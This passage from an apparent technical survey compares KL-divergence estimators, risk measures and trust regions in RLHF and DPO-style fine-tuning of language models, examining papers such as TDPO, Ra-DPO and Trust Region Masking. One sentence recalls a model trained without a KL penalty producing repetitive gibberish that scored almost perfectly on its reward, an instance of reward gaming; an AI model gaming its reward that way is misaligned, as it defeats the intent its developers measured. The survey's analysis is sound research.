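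The k2 filter makes more sense as a way to detect faults. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and tiny numerical differences between the generation and training software can change which parts it passes through. Li and colleagues describe such a change lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001, which gives a k2 of 23. They also state that their guarantees hold only with exact KL.

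Smaller mismatches of this kind occur even when the two programs have identical parameters. Qi and colleagues measured them in a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the probability ratio was highly volatile for unlikely tokens, while TV was much more stable. Part of the tail in sampled log ratios can therefore come from rounding rather than training.

### Exact, truncated and two-outcome divergences

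The most direct remedy is to compute $d_t$ from the full distributions at each position of the sampled text. Amini and colleagues prove that the sum of these exact values is an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL and never has a higher variance than k1. When they used this estimate to fine-tune GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, results varied less between runs, and the models more often achieved the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

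The computation and memory required depend on what the penalty compares. With a fixed reference model, the program has to run both models over the text anyway, and it can reduce each position to one number and discard the distributions. A trust-region method needs the distributions from generation, because recomputing them later may give slightly different numbers. Li and colleagues store them and say the exact KL requires no extra inference, but Qi and colleagues call the memory prohibitive. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a 10,000-token response takes about 3 gigabytes, and a batch of 4,096 such responses takes about 12 terabytes.

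Truncation requires much less storage. Qi and colleagues keep the 20 most likely tokens under the policy that generated the data, plus the sampled token, and group the rest into an "other" category. In one of their RLHF runs, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. If "other" holds 0.6% under both models, the error in TV is at most 0.006.

KL has no such bound. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and fine-tuning raises it to 30%. The true KL, with the fine-tuned model first, is about 3.5 nats. If the program keeps only the reference model's top tokens, that token is counted under "other". If "other" has a total probability of 0.6% under the reference model, the truncated KL is only about 0.95 nats. Keeping the top tokens of both models avoids this error.

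The cheapest option needs only the sampled token's two probabilities. It treats each distribution as having two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token":

$$d^{\text{two}} = p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}+(1-p(y))\log\frac{1-p(y)}{1-q(y)}.$$

Qi and colleagues use this estimate in DPPO, which blocks updates at positions where it is too high. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the estimate over a response and discards the whole response if the average exceeds a threshold.

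Pooling outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the proxy is a lower bound on $d_t$. It is exact when every other token's probability changes by the same factor. In that case, it gives the full divergence of 0.0014 for the rare token that falls to 0.0001 and 0.18 for the common token that falls to 0.80. The ranking is right again, and the maximum in the 10,000-position example is also correct.

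However, the proxy is a lower bound, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. If the sampled token stays at 0.5 while two others swap probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the proxy is zero but the true divergence is 0.42 nats. In the tablet example, the proxy is 0.31 for "water", 0.0006 for "food" and 0.78 for "wine". Its average is 0.42, about half the true value. Because it underestimates the divergence, the proxy is a poor substitute for k3 in a mean.

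All the rules compared earlier are monotonic, so combining lower bounds gives a lower bound on the true result. Any response that FlashREINFORCE discards has a mean KL above the threshold, but a response that passes may be above it too. Qi and colleagues found that the proxy and the top-20 version worked about equally well in training. This supports using the proxy to decide which updates to block, but they did not test how well it measures a tail.

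### How many tokens a tail needs

Computing the divergence exactly at each position removes the noise there, but the developer still has only a sample of positions. The worst 1% of 10,000 tokens is 100 values, and the worst 0.1% is ten. These values aren't independent, since one response that goes badly wrong can supply most of them. Resampling whole responses therefore gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than resampling individual tokens.

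Suppose a large change occurs at one position in 10,000. If positions are independent, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such change. If a sample of that size contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, about a quarter of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one.

Maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable, because the observed maximum tends to keep rising as the sample grows. If the largest divergences have an exponential tail with an average excess of 0.5 nats, the expected maximum rises by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in the number of tokens. A quantile or a CVaR settles towards a fixed value as the sample grows.

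The same effect biases a test on the maximum against long responses, which hard problems often need. Li and colleagues calculate that if each position exceeds the limit with probability $\nu$, a response of $T$ tokens passes with probability $(1-\nu)^T$. With $\nu = 0.0001$, 90% of 1,000-token responses pass, but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do.

No rule can detect a change in a context that the sample never reached. The guarantee in *Trust Region Masking* requires the limit to hold in every context the policy can reach. One rejected response is enough to show that it doesn't, but even if a thousand responses are accepted, 0.3% of all responses could still violate the limit. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the acceptance rate above 70%. That may be a useful warning level, but the condition is already false if 30% of responses are rejected. Testing prompts chosen to provoke large changes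 would reveal more than sampling more ordinary prompts.

### Fixed text and the model's own output

A developer can also run both models over a fixed text, such as held-out example responses. Every checkpoint is then evaluated on the same contexts, so differences between checkpoints come from the models rather than from sampling. The developer has to compute the divergences from the full distributions, because k1 and k3 are biased when neither model generated the tokens.

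Fixed text cannot be used to estimate the divergence between whole responses, because the chain rule needs contexts from the model named first in the divergence. Entesari and colleagues bound the error for their steering method, which estimates its penalty once from the unsteered model's text. The error in the penalty's gradient shrinks with the square of the steering strength, so the approximation is good for small changes. The bound offers little assurance for large changes, because one of its constants contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 390 for 150,000 tokens.

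Measuring divergence on the model's own output has the opposite weakness, because the divergence can fall once the model has settled into a bad pattern, as it did for the silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. On ordinary conversations, the same teacher would probably have diverged sharply at many of its turns, because the reference model gives speaking a high probability in those contexts.

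## Risk measures in preference optimization and RLHF

Direct preference optimization (DPO) already runs both the fine-tuned model and the reference model over pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so computing the exact divergence at each position takes little extra compute. TDPO and Ra-DPO both add such a divergence to the DPO loss, and Ra-DPO replaces one of the averages in it with a risk measure. Other methods apply risk measures to the rewards of whole responses.

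### The missing limit in DPO

DPO starts from the optimal policy under an ordinary KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Both responses have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels and the reward model is no longer needed. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, with

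$$u=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}.$$

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this token-by-token form, in which the loss depends only on the totals over tokens. If the preferred response gains 20 nats on the rejected one and $\beta=0.1$, then $u=2$ and the loss is 0.13, whether the 20 nats come from one token or from a thousand.

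The loss does not limit the log ratio at any position. If 90% of the labels for a pair favored the first response, the loss would be lowest at $u=\log 9$, a gap of 22 nats. But if each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

The loss also doesn't depend on the probability of any token that appears in neither response. In the tablet example, the log ratio of "water" is −0.41 regardless of where its lost probability goes. The KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first is 0.79 nats if most of that probability goes to "wine", but 0.33 if all of it goes to "food".

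Zhu and colleagues found that running DPO until its loss stopped falling removed its benefit. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 41.7% at the usual settings to 30.7%, about the same as the 30.6% it scored before any preference training. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the win rate fell from 30.4% to 17.9%, below the original model's 21.4%. They did not report the divergence, so the missing limit is only a plausible cause.

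### TDPO's sequential KL

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that during DPO training the model moved away from the reference much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. They measured this with the sequential KL divergence,

$$D(y)=\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\parallel\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

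This divergence has the reference model as its first argument and is computed over the tokens of a given response. Its average over responses equals the whole-response divergence only if the reference model generated them.

Their method, TDPO, adds this quantity to the DPO loss. The derivation treats each token as a separate decision with its own KL penalty. Let $Q(s,z)$ be the expected total reward if the model chooses token $z$ in context $s$ and the reference model then finishes the response. The optimal policy in that context is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,z)/\beta}$, so

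$$Q(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

Now the constant depends on the context. The two responses pass through different contexts, so their constants no longer cancel as they did in DPO. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the average of $Q$ over the tokens the reference model might choose, written $V(s)$. Since $Z(s)$ is the same for every token in a context, it drops out:

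$$Q(s,y_t)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\parallel\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Summing over positions and comparing the two responses gives the loss of the first version, TDPO₁:

$$-\log\sigma(u-\delta),\qquad \delta=\beta D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w).$$

Because of these signs, training lowers the loss by reducing the divergence on the rejected response, but also by increasing it on the preferred one. The second version, TDPO₂, uses a stop-gradient to remove the second incentive: the value of $D(y_w)$ still enters the loss but isn't differentiated. A large divergence on the preferred response then only makes the update for that pair smaller. TDPO₂ also multiplies $\delta$ by a coefficient, here written $\lambda$.

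TDPO₂ still doesn't set a limit at any position. Suppose the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of $q$ and training drives its current probability $p$ towards zero. DPO's $u$ contains $-\beta\log p$, which grows as $p$ falls. The penalty contributes $+\lambda\beta q\log p$, which cancels a share $\lambda q$ of that growth. With $\lambda=0.5$, it cancels 45% when $q$ is 90%, but only 0.5% when $q$ is 1%. The penalty can stop $p$ from falling only if $\lambda q$ is at least 1. Zeng and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 in one experiment, found that the higher ones made the reward hard to optimize, and used 0.5 from then on.

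That experiment trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at a similar divergence, and TDPO₂ did best. The next experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant in which people marked the better of two replies. The comparison included a version of DPO that uses the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument.

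| Method | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy of 25 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with the reference model first | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO₂ was better on both measures, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the other methods' on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

Zhu and colleagues later found almost no difference in quality between DPO and TDPO. They trained newer models, mostly on pairs built by generating five responses to each prompt and using a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) to pick the best and worst. The table gives win rates in percent.

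| Starting model and source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 | 40.7 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B after supervised tuning only, UltraFeedback | 9.9 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

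On MT-Bench, DPO had a higher win rate than TDPO in three of the five settings, by 3 to 4 points. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which weights each token's log ratio by an estimated reward, but they had no obvious reason to favor DPO over TDPO. Their tests measured answer quality, not diversity or distance from the reference model, so TDPO may still keep a model closer to its reference. If it did so here, it made little difference to how often the judge preferred the answers.

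### Static and nested risk measures

At a single position, the only average in TDPO that could hide a tail is the one over the vocabulary, which it uses to compute $V(s)$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* that this average ignores everything about the distribution except its mean, and therefore can't guarantee a low risk of drifting from the reference model. Their method, Ra-DPO, replaces the average with a risk measure.

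A generated response is a sequence of steps, and there are two ways to apply a risk measure to a sequence. A static measure applies once, to the total. A nested measure applies at every step, starting from the last:

$$\rho_0\big(G_0+\rho_1(G_1+\dots+\rho_T(G_T))\big),$$

where $G_t$ is the cost or reward at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ is the risk measure for that step.

Suppose two independent steps each have a penalty of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, and the measure is CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. The total penalty is 2 with probability 1% and 1 with probability 18%, so the static CVaR is 1.1. The nested calculation starts with the second step, whose worst 10% averages 1. Adding this to the first step's penalty and averaging the worst 10% again gives 2, the total when both steps incur the penalty. With a hundred such steps, the static CVaR is about 15.5 and the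 nested one is 100.

Zhang and colleagues accept this extra caution because a nested measure can be computed recursively, so the best choice at each step depends only on the current state, whereas under a static measure it can also depend on earlier steps. This objection to static measures is weaker for language models than in, say, robotics, because the context already contains everything generated so far. The recursion still makes the mathematics easier and lets them reuse TDPO's derivation.

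### From TDPO to Ra-DPO

The derivation changes TDPO's in one place. Instead of subtracting the average of $Q$ over the reference model's tokens, Ra-DPO subtracts a risk measure $\Phi$ of it. The constant $\log Z(s)$ still drops out, because $\Phi$ is translation invariant. TDPO's sequential KL then becomes what Zhang and colleagues call the sequential risk ratio:

$$D_{\Phi}(y)=\sum_{t}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

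The rest of the loss is unchanged. There are again two versions, the second with a stop-gradient and a coefficient. If $\Phi$ is the mean, the method is TDPO. The experiments use CVaR or the entropic risk measure (the soft maximum).

This formula is no longer nested. At each position, $\Phi$ combines the log ratios of the candidate tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss sums the results over positions. Ra-DPO with CVaR therefore applies CVaR over the vocabulary at each position rather than over positions, so it doesn't single out the most altered places in a response.

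The tail that CVaR averages also depends on the sign of the log-ratio. Strictly, the derivation subtracts $\Phi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but Zhang and colleagues rewrite this as adding $\Phi$ of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$. The two are equal when $\Phi$ is a mean but not when it is CVaR, because reversing the sign exchanges the upper and lower tails. The resulting loss may still work as a penalty, but it doesn't follow exactly from their objective.

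The paper defines CVaR so that the tail consists of the tokens whose probability fell most. Its formula for the entropic measure has a minus sign in the exponent, so that measure emphasizes the tokens whose probability rose. The tablet example shows how much this difference matters. The CVaR column uses the worst 5% of the reference model's probability, and the entropic column uses a temperature of 1/5. The experiments include both settings.

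| Change at one position | Mean (TDPO) | CVaR | Entropic, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wine" rises from 1% to 30% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.48 |
| "wine" falls from 30% to 1% | 0.79 | 3.40 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the tokens that lost probability are almost entirely "water", which fell from 90% to 60%, so CVaR is the log ratio of "water". CVaR doesn't include the thirtyfold rise of "wine". Without the minus sign, the entropic values would be 0.39 and 3.16, close to those for CVaR. A developer who wants to stop a model from producing tokens that were very unlikely under the reference model would need the version with the minus sign, while one who wants to preserve the reference model's options would need the version without it.

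Taking a CVaR over the vocabulary also gives small shifts spread over many positions more weight relative to large isolated changes, whereas a CVaR over positions would do the opposite. If an even choice between two tokens shifts to 55–45, the TDPO penalty is 0.005 nats, because the rise of one token nearly cancels the fall of the other. The CVaR in Ra-DPO includes only the token that fell, so it is 0.105 nats, 21 times as much. When "wine" falls from 30% to 1%, the CVaR is only about four times the mean. That fall therefore adds as much as 157 of the small shifts under TDPO, but only as much as 32 under Ra-DPO.

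Ra-DPO₂ with CVaR also restrains the lowering of rejected tokens more than TDPO₂ does. As a rejected token's probability goes to zero, TDPO₂ cancels a share $\lambda q$ of DPO's gain from lowering it further, where $q$ is the token's starting probability. With CVaR over the worst share $\alpha$ of the vocabulary, Ra-DPO₂ cancels a share $\lambda\min(1,q/\alpha)$. For $\lambda=0.5$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $q=0.1$, TDPO₂ cancels 5% of the gain and Ra-DPO₂ cancels 50%. But for any $\lambda$ below 1, DPO's gain is still larger than the penalty, so training can keep lowering the token's probability indefinitely.

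### Ra-DPO's experiments

Zhang and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with GPT-2 Large and the Anthropic HH experiment with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They judged the models by sequential KL and by reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the log ratio with the reference model ranks the preferred response higher.

On IMDb, Ra-DPO₁ with CVaR matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with less divergence. In the reported comparison on Anthropic HH, Ra-DPO₂ almost always had higher accuracy and lower divergence than TDPO₂ across four values of $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.9. The advantage in accuracy is uncertain, because when Pythia-1.4B was trained with three random seeds at $\lambda=0.5$, Ra-DPO's accuracy was only comparable to TDPO's, though it varied less between seeds and the divergence stayed low.

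The reduction in divergence was largest when $\lambda$ was small. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the risk measure responds to large deviations even when its weight in the loss is low. A simpler explanation is that CVaR is never below the mean, so at the same $\lambda$ Ra-DPO₂ applies a stronger penalty to the rejected response. In the examples above, the penalty was between 1.3 and 21 times as large. Separating the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength would require raising $\lambda$ for TDPO₂ until the two methods had the same divergence, then comparing their accuracy.

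A risk-averse method might be expected to reduce the largest per-token divergences, but the score used, sequential KL, doesn't measure this. It is a sum of averages, so it can fall even if the largest divergences don't. The main results include neither a high percentile of the per-token divergences nor their maximum.

They also used AlpacaEval to compare answers from models trained on Anthropic HH. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

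| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7 ± 0.5 | 52.1 ± 1.8 |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9 ± 0.5 | 53.5 ± 1.8 |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0 ± 0.6 | 51.9 ± 1.8 |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 1.6 |
| PPO (trained on fixed data) | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 52.1 ± 1.8 |
| KTO | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 51.5 ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 44.7 ± 0.4 | 51.1 ± 1.9 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and KTO trains on single responses marked as good or bad. The raw win rates are all within about 2.5 points of each other, and their error ranges overlap. The differences appear only after the correction for length, which lowers DPO's win rate by more than 6 points because DPO models tend to write long answers. The results are also easier to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, because the uncorrected win rates of DPO and TDPO are very close in both papers.

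The paper by Zhang and colleagues is inconsistent about which model the answers were compared against. The text says it was a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the Open Assistant project, but the table's caption says it was a version of GPT-4. The Pythia model is much more likely, since a small Pythia model would be unlikely to win half its comparisons with GPT-4. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but a 55.7% win rate against the 12-billion-parameter model would be modest.

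Zhang and colleagues also say that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for tasks such as moderating harmful content, because it aims to prevent damage to the model's reasoning and decisions. For safety, they recommend a method that models harm separately.

### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, develops such a method, called RSA. RSA trains the model in two stages. The first makes the model more helpful. The second trains on harmlessness labels with the same kind of loss as Ra-DPO₂, using the model from the first stage as its reference. The risk measure in the second stage therefore restrains drift from the helpful model rather than from the original one.

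In theory, RSA maximizes reward subject to a limit on harm. Such methods usually adjust the weight of the harm penalty during training, which can be unstable when the measurements are noisy. To avoid this, a practical variant trains the second stage once with a deliberately large weight on safety, then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safer one. The developer sets the balance between helpfulness and safety by choosing the proportions of the average.

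The formula for the optimal policy in the second stage seems to contain a sign error. As printed, it multiplies a token's probability by a factor that grows with its expected cost, so it would favor harmful tokens. The loss avoids the problem if the safer response in each pair is treated as the preferred one.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, in which annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the trained model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, and on 569 multi-turn interactions from the safety benchmark R-Judge. They report high helpfulness, strong safety and a significant reduction in rare, severe harms.

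The reduction in those harms may not come from the risk measure. As in Ra-DPO, the measure applies to log ratios over the vocabulary, while the loss remains an ordinary average over pairs. Each label records which response was safer but not by how much. A pair with a catastrophic response therefore enters the loss in the same way as a pair with a mildly rude one, and the loss gives the model no direct information about how severe a harm is.

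### Tails of the reward

To target severe failures directly, a method has to measure how bad each response is. The risk-averse fine-tuning of Chaudhary and colleagues does this with a static risk measure, the CVaR of whole-response returns.

A KL penalty combined with this objective has a simple optimal policy. If $c$ is the reward at the edge of the worst share $\alpha$, the policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,c-r(x,y))}{\alpha\beta}\right).$$

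Ordinary RLHF reweights the reference model's responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The CVaR version gives the same weight to all responses with rewards above the threshold $c$, so it does not favor better answers among them. Below $c$, a difference in reward counts $1/\alpha$ times as much as in ordinary RLHF. If CVaR averages over the worst 5%, this is equivalent to making $\beta$ twenty times smaller for responses below $c$. The objective is risk-averse about rewards, but it allows much more divergence from the reference to avoid a bad outcome.

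A developer could also constrain a quantile of the reward, for example by requiring that at most 1% of responses score below a threshold $c$. With a KL penalty, the solution is the same as if every response that scores at least $c$ received a fixed bonus to its reward. A response just below the threshold misses the same bonus as a disastrous one, which is the usual weakness of a quantile.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its condition, first-order stochastic dominance, requires the fine-tuned model to exceed any given cost no more often than the reference model does. The method can also target the mean, CVaR or other spectral risk measures by weighting the quantiles differently. The paper reports fewer safety violations than with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost, and competitive helpfulness.

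Chaudhary and colleagues fix the risk level before training, so a developer who wants a more cautious model has to train another one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single policy that takes the risk level as an input. The developer can then change the level when using the model, even to one that did not occur in training. The same paper describes Prompt Risk Control, which needs no fine-tuning and chooses among prompts using statistical upper bounds on the mean or the CVaR of the loss.

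### Low rewards and large divergences

None of these reward-based methods limits the divergence at individual positions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* does compare the trained model with the reference model, but only on costs. A model that answered every request with the same harmless sentence could satisfy the dominance condition, even though its text would have almost nothing in common with the reference model's.

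A response can have a low reward without containing any large divergence. If the reference model already produces toxic text for some prompts and fine-tuning leaves those responses unchanged, their rewards are low and $d_t$ is zero at every position. Conversely, the repetitive gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues obtained without a KL penalty scored almost perfectly on the reward they were training with. A CVaR of the reward would not have prevented it, because it would never have been in the worst share of the rewards.

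Correcting the reward's tail can create a tail in the divergence. Suppose the reference model replies harmfully to 10% of requests, all from one sixth of the prompts, where its rate of harmful replies is 60%. To bring the overall rate down to 1%, fine-tuning has to reduce the rate on those prompts to 6%. By the two-outcome formula, this requires a divergence of at least 0.67 nats on each of those prompts, though the average over all prompts can be as low as 0.11 nats. If the first token decides whether the model complies or refuses, all 0.67 nats fall at that position.

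In this example, the low-reward responses had no divergence before training. After training, the largest divergences occur on prompts where 94% of the responses are harmless. A strict limit on the maximum per-token divergence would block the change that optimizing the CVaR of the reward was meant to produce.

Some algorithms apply the CVaR to a return that already includes the KL penalty, as returns in RLHF commonly do. A response can then fall into the worst share either because the reward model scored it badly or because its log ratios added up to a large total. The CVaR still applies to the total for the response, regardless of how the log ratios are spread over its tokens.

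## Maximum against average in trust regions for reinforcement learning

The most direct tests of a maximum against an average come from trust regions, which limit the distance from the policy that generated the training data, not from a frozen reference model. That policy is usually only a few updates old, so a trust region doesn't keep a model close to its original behavior. If each update shifts the log-odds between two tokens by 0.02, the KL divergence per update is at most about 0.00005 nats, but 300 such updates in the same direction turn a 50/50 choice into 99.8% against 0.2%. The mathematics of the combining rules and the effects of response length still apply to a penalty against a fixed reference. The thresholds don't carry over, and a rule that keeps training stable may not best preserve the original model's behavior.

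### The estimate that a trust region protects

Reinforcement learning requires using responses from an earlier policy to predict how well an updated policy will perform. The usual prediction, called the surrogate, weights each token by its new probability divided by its old one. This corrects for how often the new policy chooses a token in a given context, but the contexts keep the frequencies they had under the old policy.

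Suppose the old policy always succeeds and reaches a certain context in 0.1% of its responses. The new policy reaches that context in 5% of its responses and always fails there. The surrogate predicts that the success rate will fall by 0.1 percentage points, but it falls by 5. The total variation (TV) between the policies is 1 within that context, but averaged over the old policy's contexts it is only 0.049 at the position that leads into the context and 0.001 at the position where the new policy fails.

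Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) proves that a new policy's true improvement is at least the surrogate's predicted improvement minus a penalty based on the largest divergence in any state. (For a language model, a state is a context.) The penalty is proportional to the square of the largest TV, or to the largest KL. If the predicted improvement exceeds the penalty, the new policy must be better. Enforcing a limit in every state was impractical, so the algorithm people ran limited the average KL over the states in its data, which the guarantee didn't cover.

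Some bounds avoid the maximum TV, but they are less able to certify an improvement. Qi and colleagues prove one for language models that subtracts $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the per-token TVs, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most $2\xi$ times that sum, so the bound never certifies an improvement. A similar bound from Hu and colleagues multiplies the expected TV at each position by the number of positions after it. It can certify an improvement only if enough of the predicted gain comes from the last token. The penalty in TRPO's theorem instead shrinks with the square of the largest TV, so a small enough step can bring it below the predicted gain. Averages alone can't give such a penalty, since the surrogate's error in the example was 0.049, exactly the average TV at the earlier position.

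### Bounds for a response of 4,096 tokens

The surrogate's error comes from pairs of positions. A change in the policy at the earlier position alters how often a later context occurs, and the new policy also behaves differently in that context. A response of $T = 4{,}096$ tokens has 8.4 million such pairs. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the TV is at most $\varepsilon$ in every context, the classical proof bounds the error by $4\varepsilon^2$ per pair, or $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$ in total.

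Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds for Trust Region Masking and compared them in a case where the largest KL in any context is 0.0001 nats.

| What the bound uses | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Largest KL, classical proof | 1,677 |
| Largest KL, with the chain rule | 35.0 |
| Largest KL, and a whole-response KL of 0.01 nats | 8.2 |
| Largest TV of 0.005, and a whole-response TV of 0.05 | 4.1 |

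By the chain rule, KL adds up along a response, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the shift in the contexts using the square root of the sum. This bound grows with the square root of the number of earlier tokens, whereas the bound in the classical proof grows in proportion to that number.

The two lowest bounds also assume that the distribution over whole responses has barely changed, with a total divergence of 0.01 nats over 4,096 positions. That is a mean of about 0.0000024 nats per position, about forty times below the maximum. Li and colleagues stress that all their bounds depend on the maximum, but their best one multiplies it by a whole-response divergence. A developer who limited only the maximum KL would be left with a bound of 35.

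Even 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward. The guarantee would apply only if the surrogate predicted a gain above 4.1, although a whole-response TV of 0.05 means that the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. The guarantee is therefore vacuous in this example, although Li and colleagues call it non-vacuous. The limits they use in training are also far looser. With a largest KL of 0.05 nats, the bound from the maximum alone would be about 2,600 for a response of this length. The theory explains why a large divergence in one context is dangerous, but only experiments can justify a particular threshold.

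### Rejecting whole responses

Trust Region Masking computes the exact KL divergence at every position of each sampled response, with the generating policy as the first argument. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the method excludes the whole response from the update. One variant tests the mean instead, and another requires a response to pass both tests. The method still divides the gradient by the full batch size, so each rejected response contributes zero to the average.

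Li and colleagues reject the whole response because dropping the gradient of one token doesn't bring the two policies closer together, and the later tokens still have that token in their context.

They also point out a gap in PPO's clipping. If a token in a below-average response has become more likely since the policy generated it, PPO doesn't clip the ratio, because the update will lower the token's probability again. That makes sense when training caused the rise. But if a routing difference between the generation and training software has raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the ratio is 900, and PPO makes an update 900 times too large in response to a numerical fault. (The paper has these two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.)

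The method's guarantee applies only if no reachable context exceeds the KL limit, in which case the test never rejects a response. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and use the test in practice to check whether the condition has failed and to keep a few enormous ratios out of the gradient. They also prove a version without the condition, which takes the surrogate's prediction for the accepted responses and subtracts an error bound, the share of rejected responses and the whole-response TV. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the gain on accepted responses can't exceed that TV, so this version can't guarantee an improvement either.

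The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with different software for generation and training so that the two policies never matched exactly. The measure of mismatch was the gap between the average log probabilities that the two programs assigned to each response. PPO's clipping widened this gap and lowered the score on AIME 2025, compared with weighting tokens by their ratios without clipping. Training stayed stable with either a maximum test at 0.05 nats or a mean test at 0.001 nats. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the mean each failed alone, but training was stable when responses had to pass both tests.

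Li and colleagues explain the combined test's success by saying that the maximum test catches outliers while the mean test limits accumulated drift. The arithmetic supports this. In a 4,000-token response, a mean limit of 0.002 nats allows one token to diverge by 8 nats, and a maximum limit of 0.1 nats allows a total divergence of 400 nats. But the combined test rejects every response that either test would reject, so it may have worked simply because it discarded more responses. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to tighten each single test until it rejected as many responses as the combined test.

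### The bias against long responses

Because a maximum test rejects long responses more often than short ones, the model learns less from long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues propose two alternatives. The simpler one averages $|\rho_t-1|$ over the response, where $\rho_t$ is the sampled token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. They recommend a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. The expected value of $|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the TV at that position, so the average is a noisy estimate of twice the mean TV. The other gives less weight to tokens near the end, since fewer tokens follow them.

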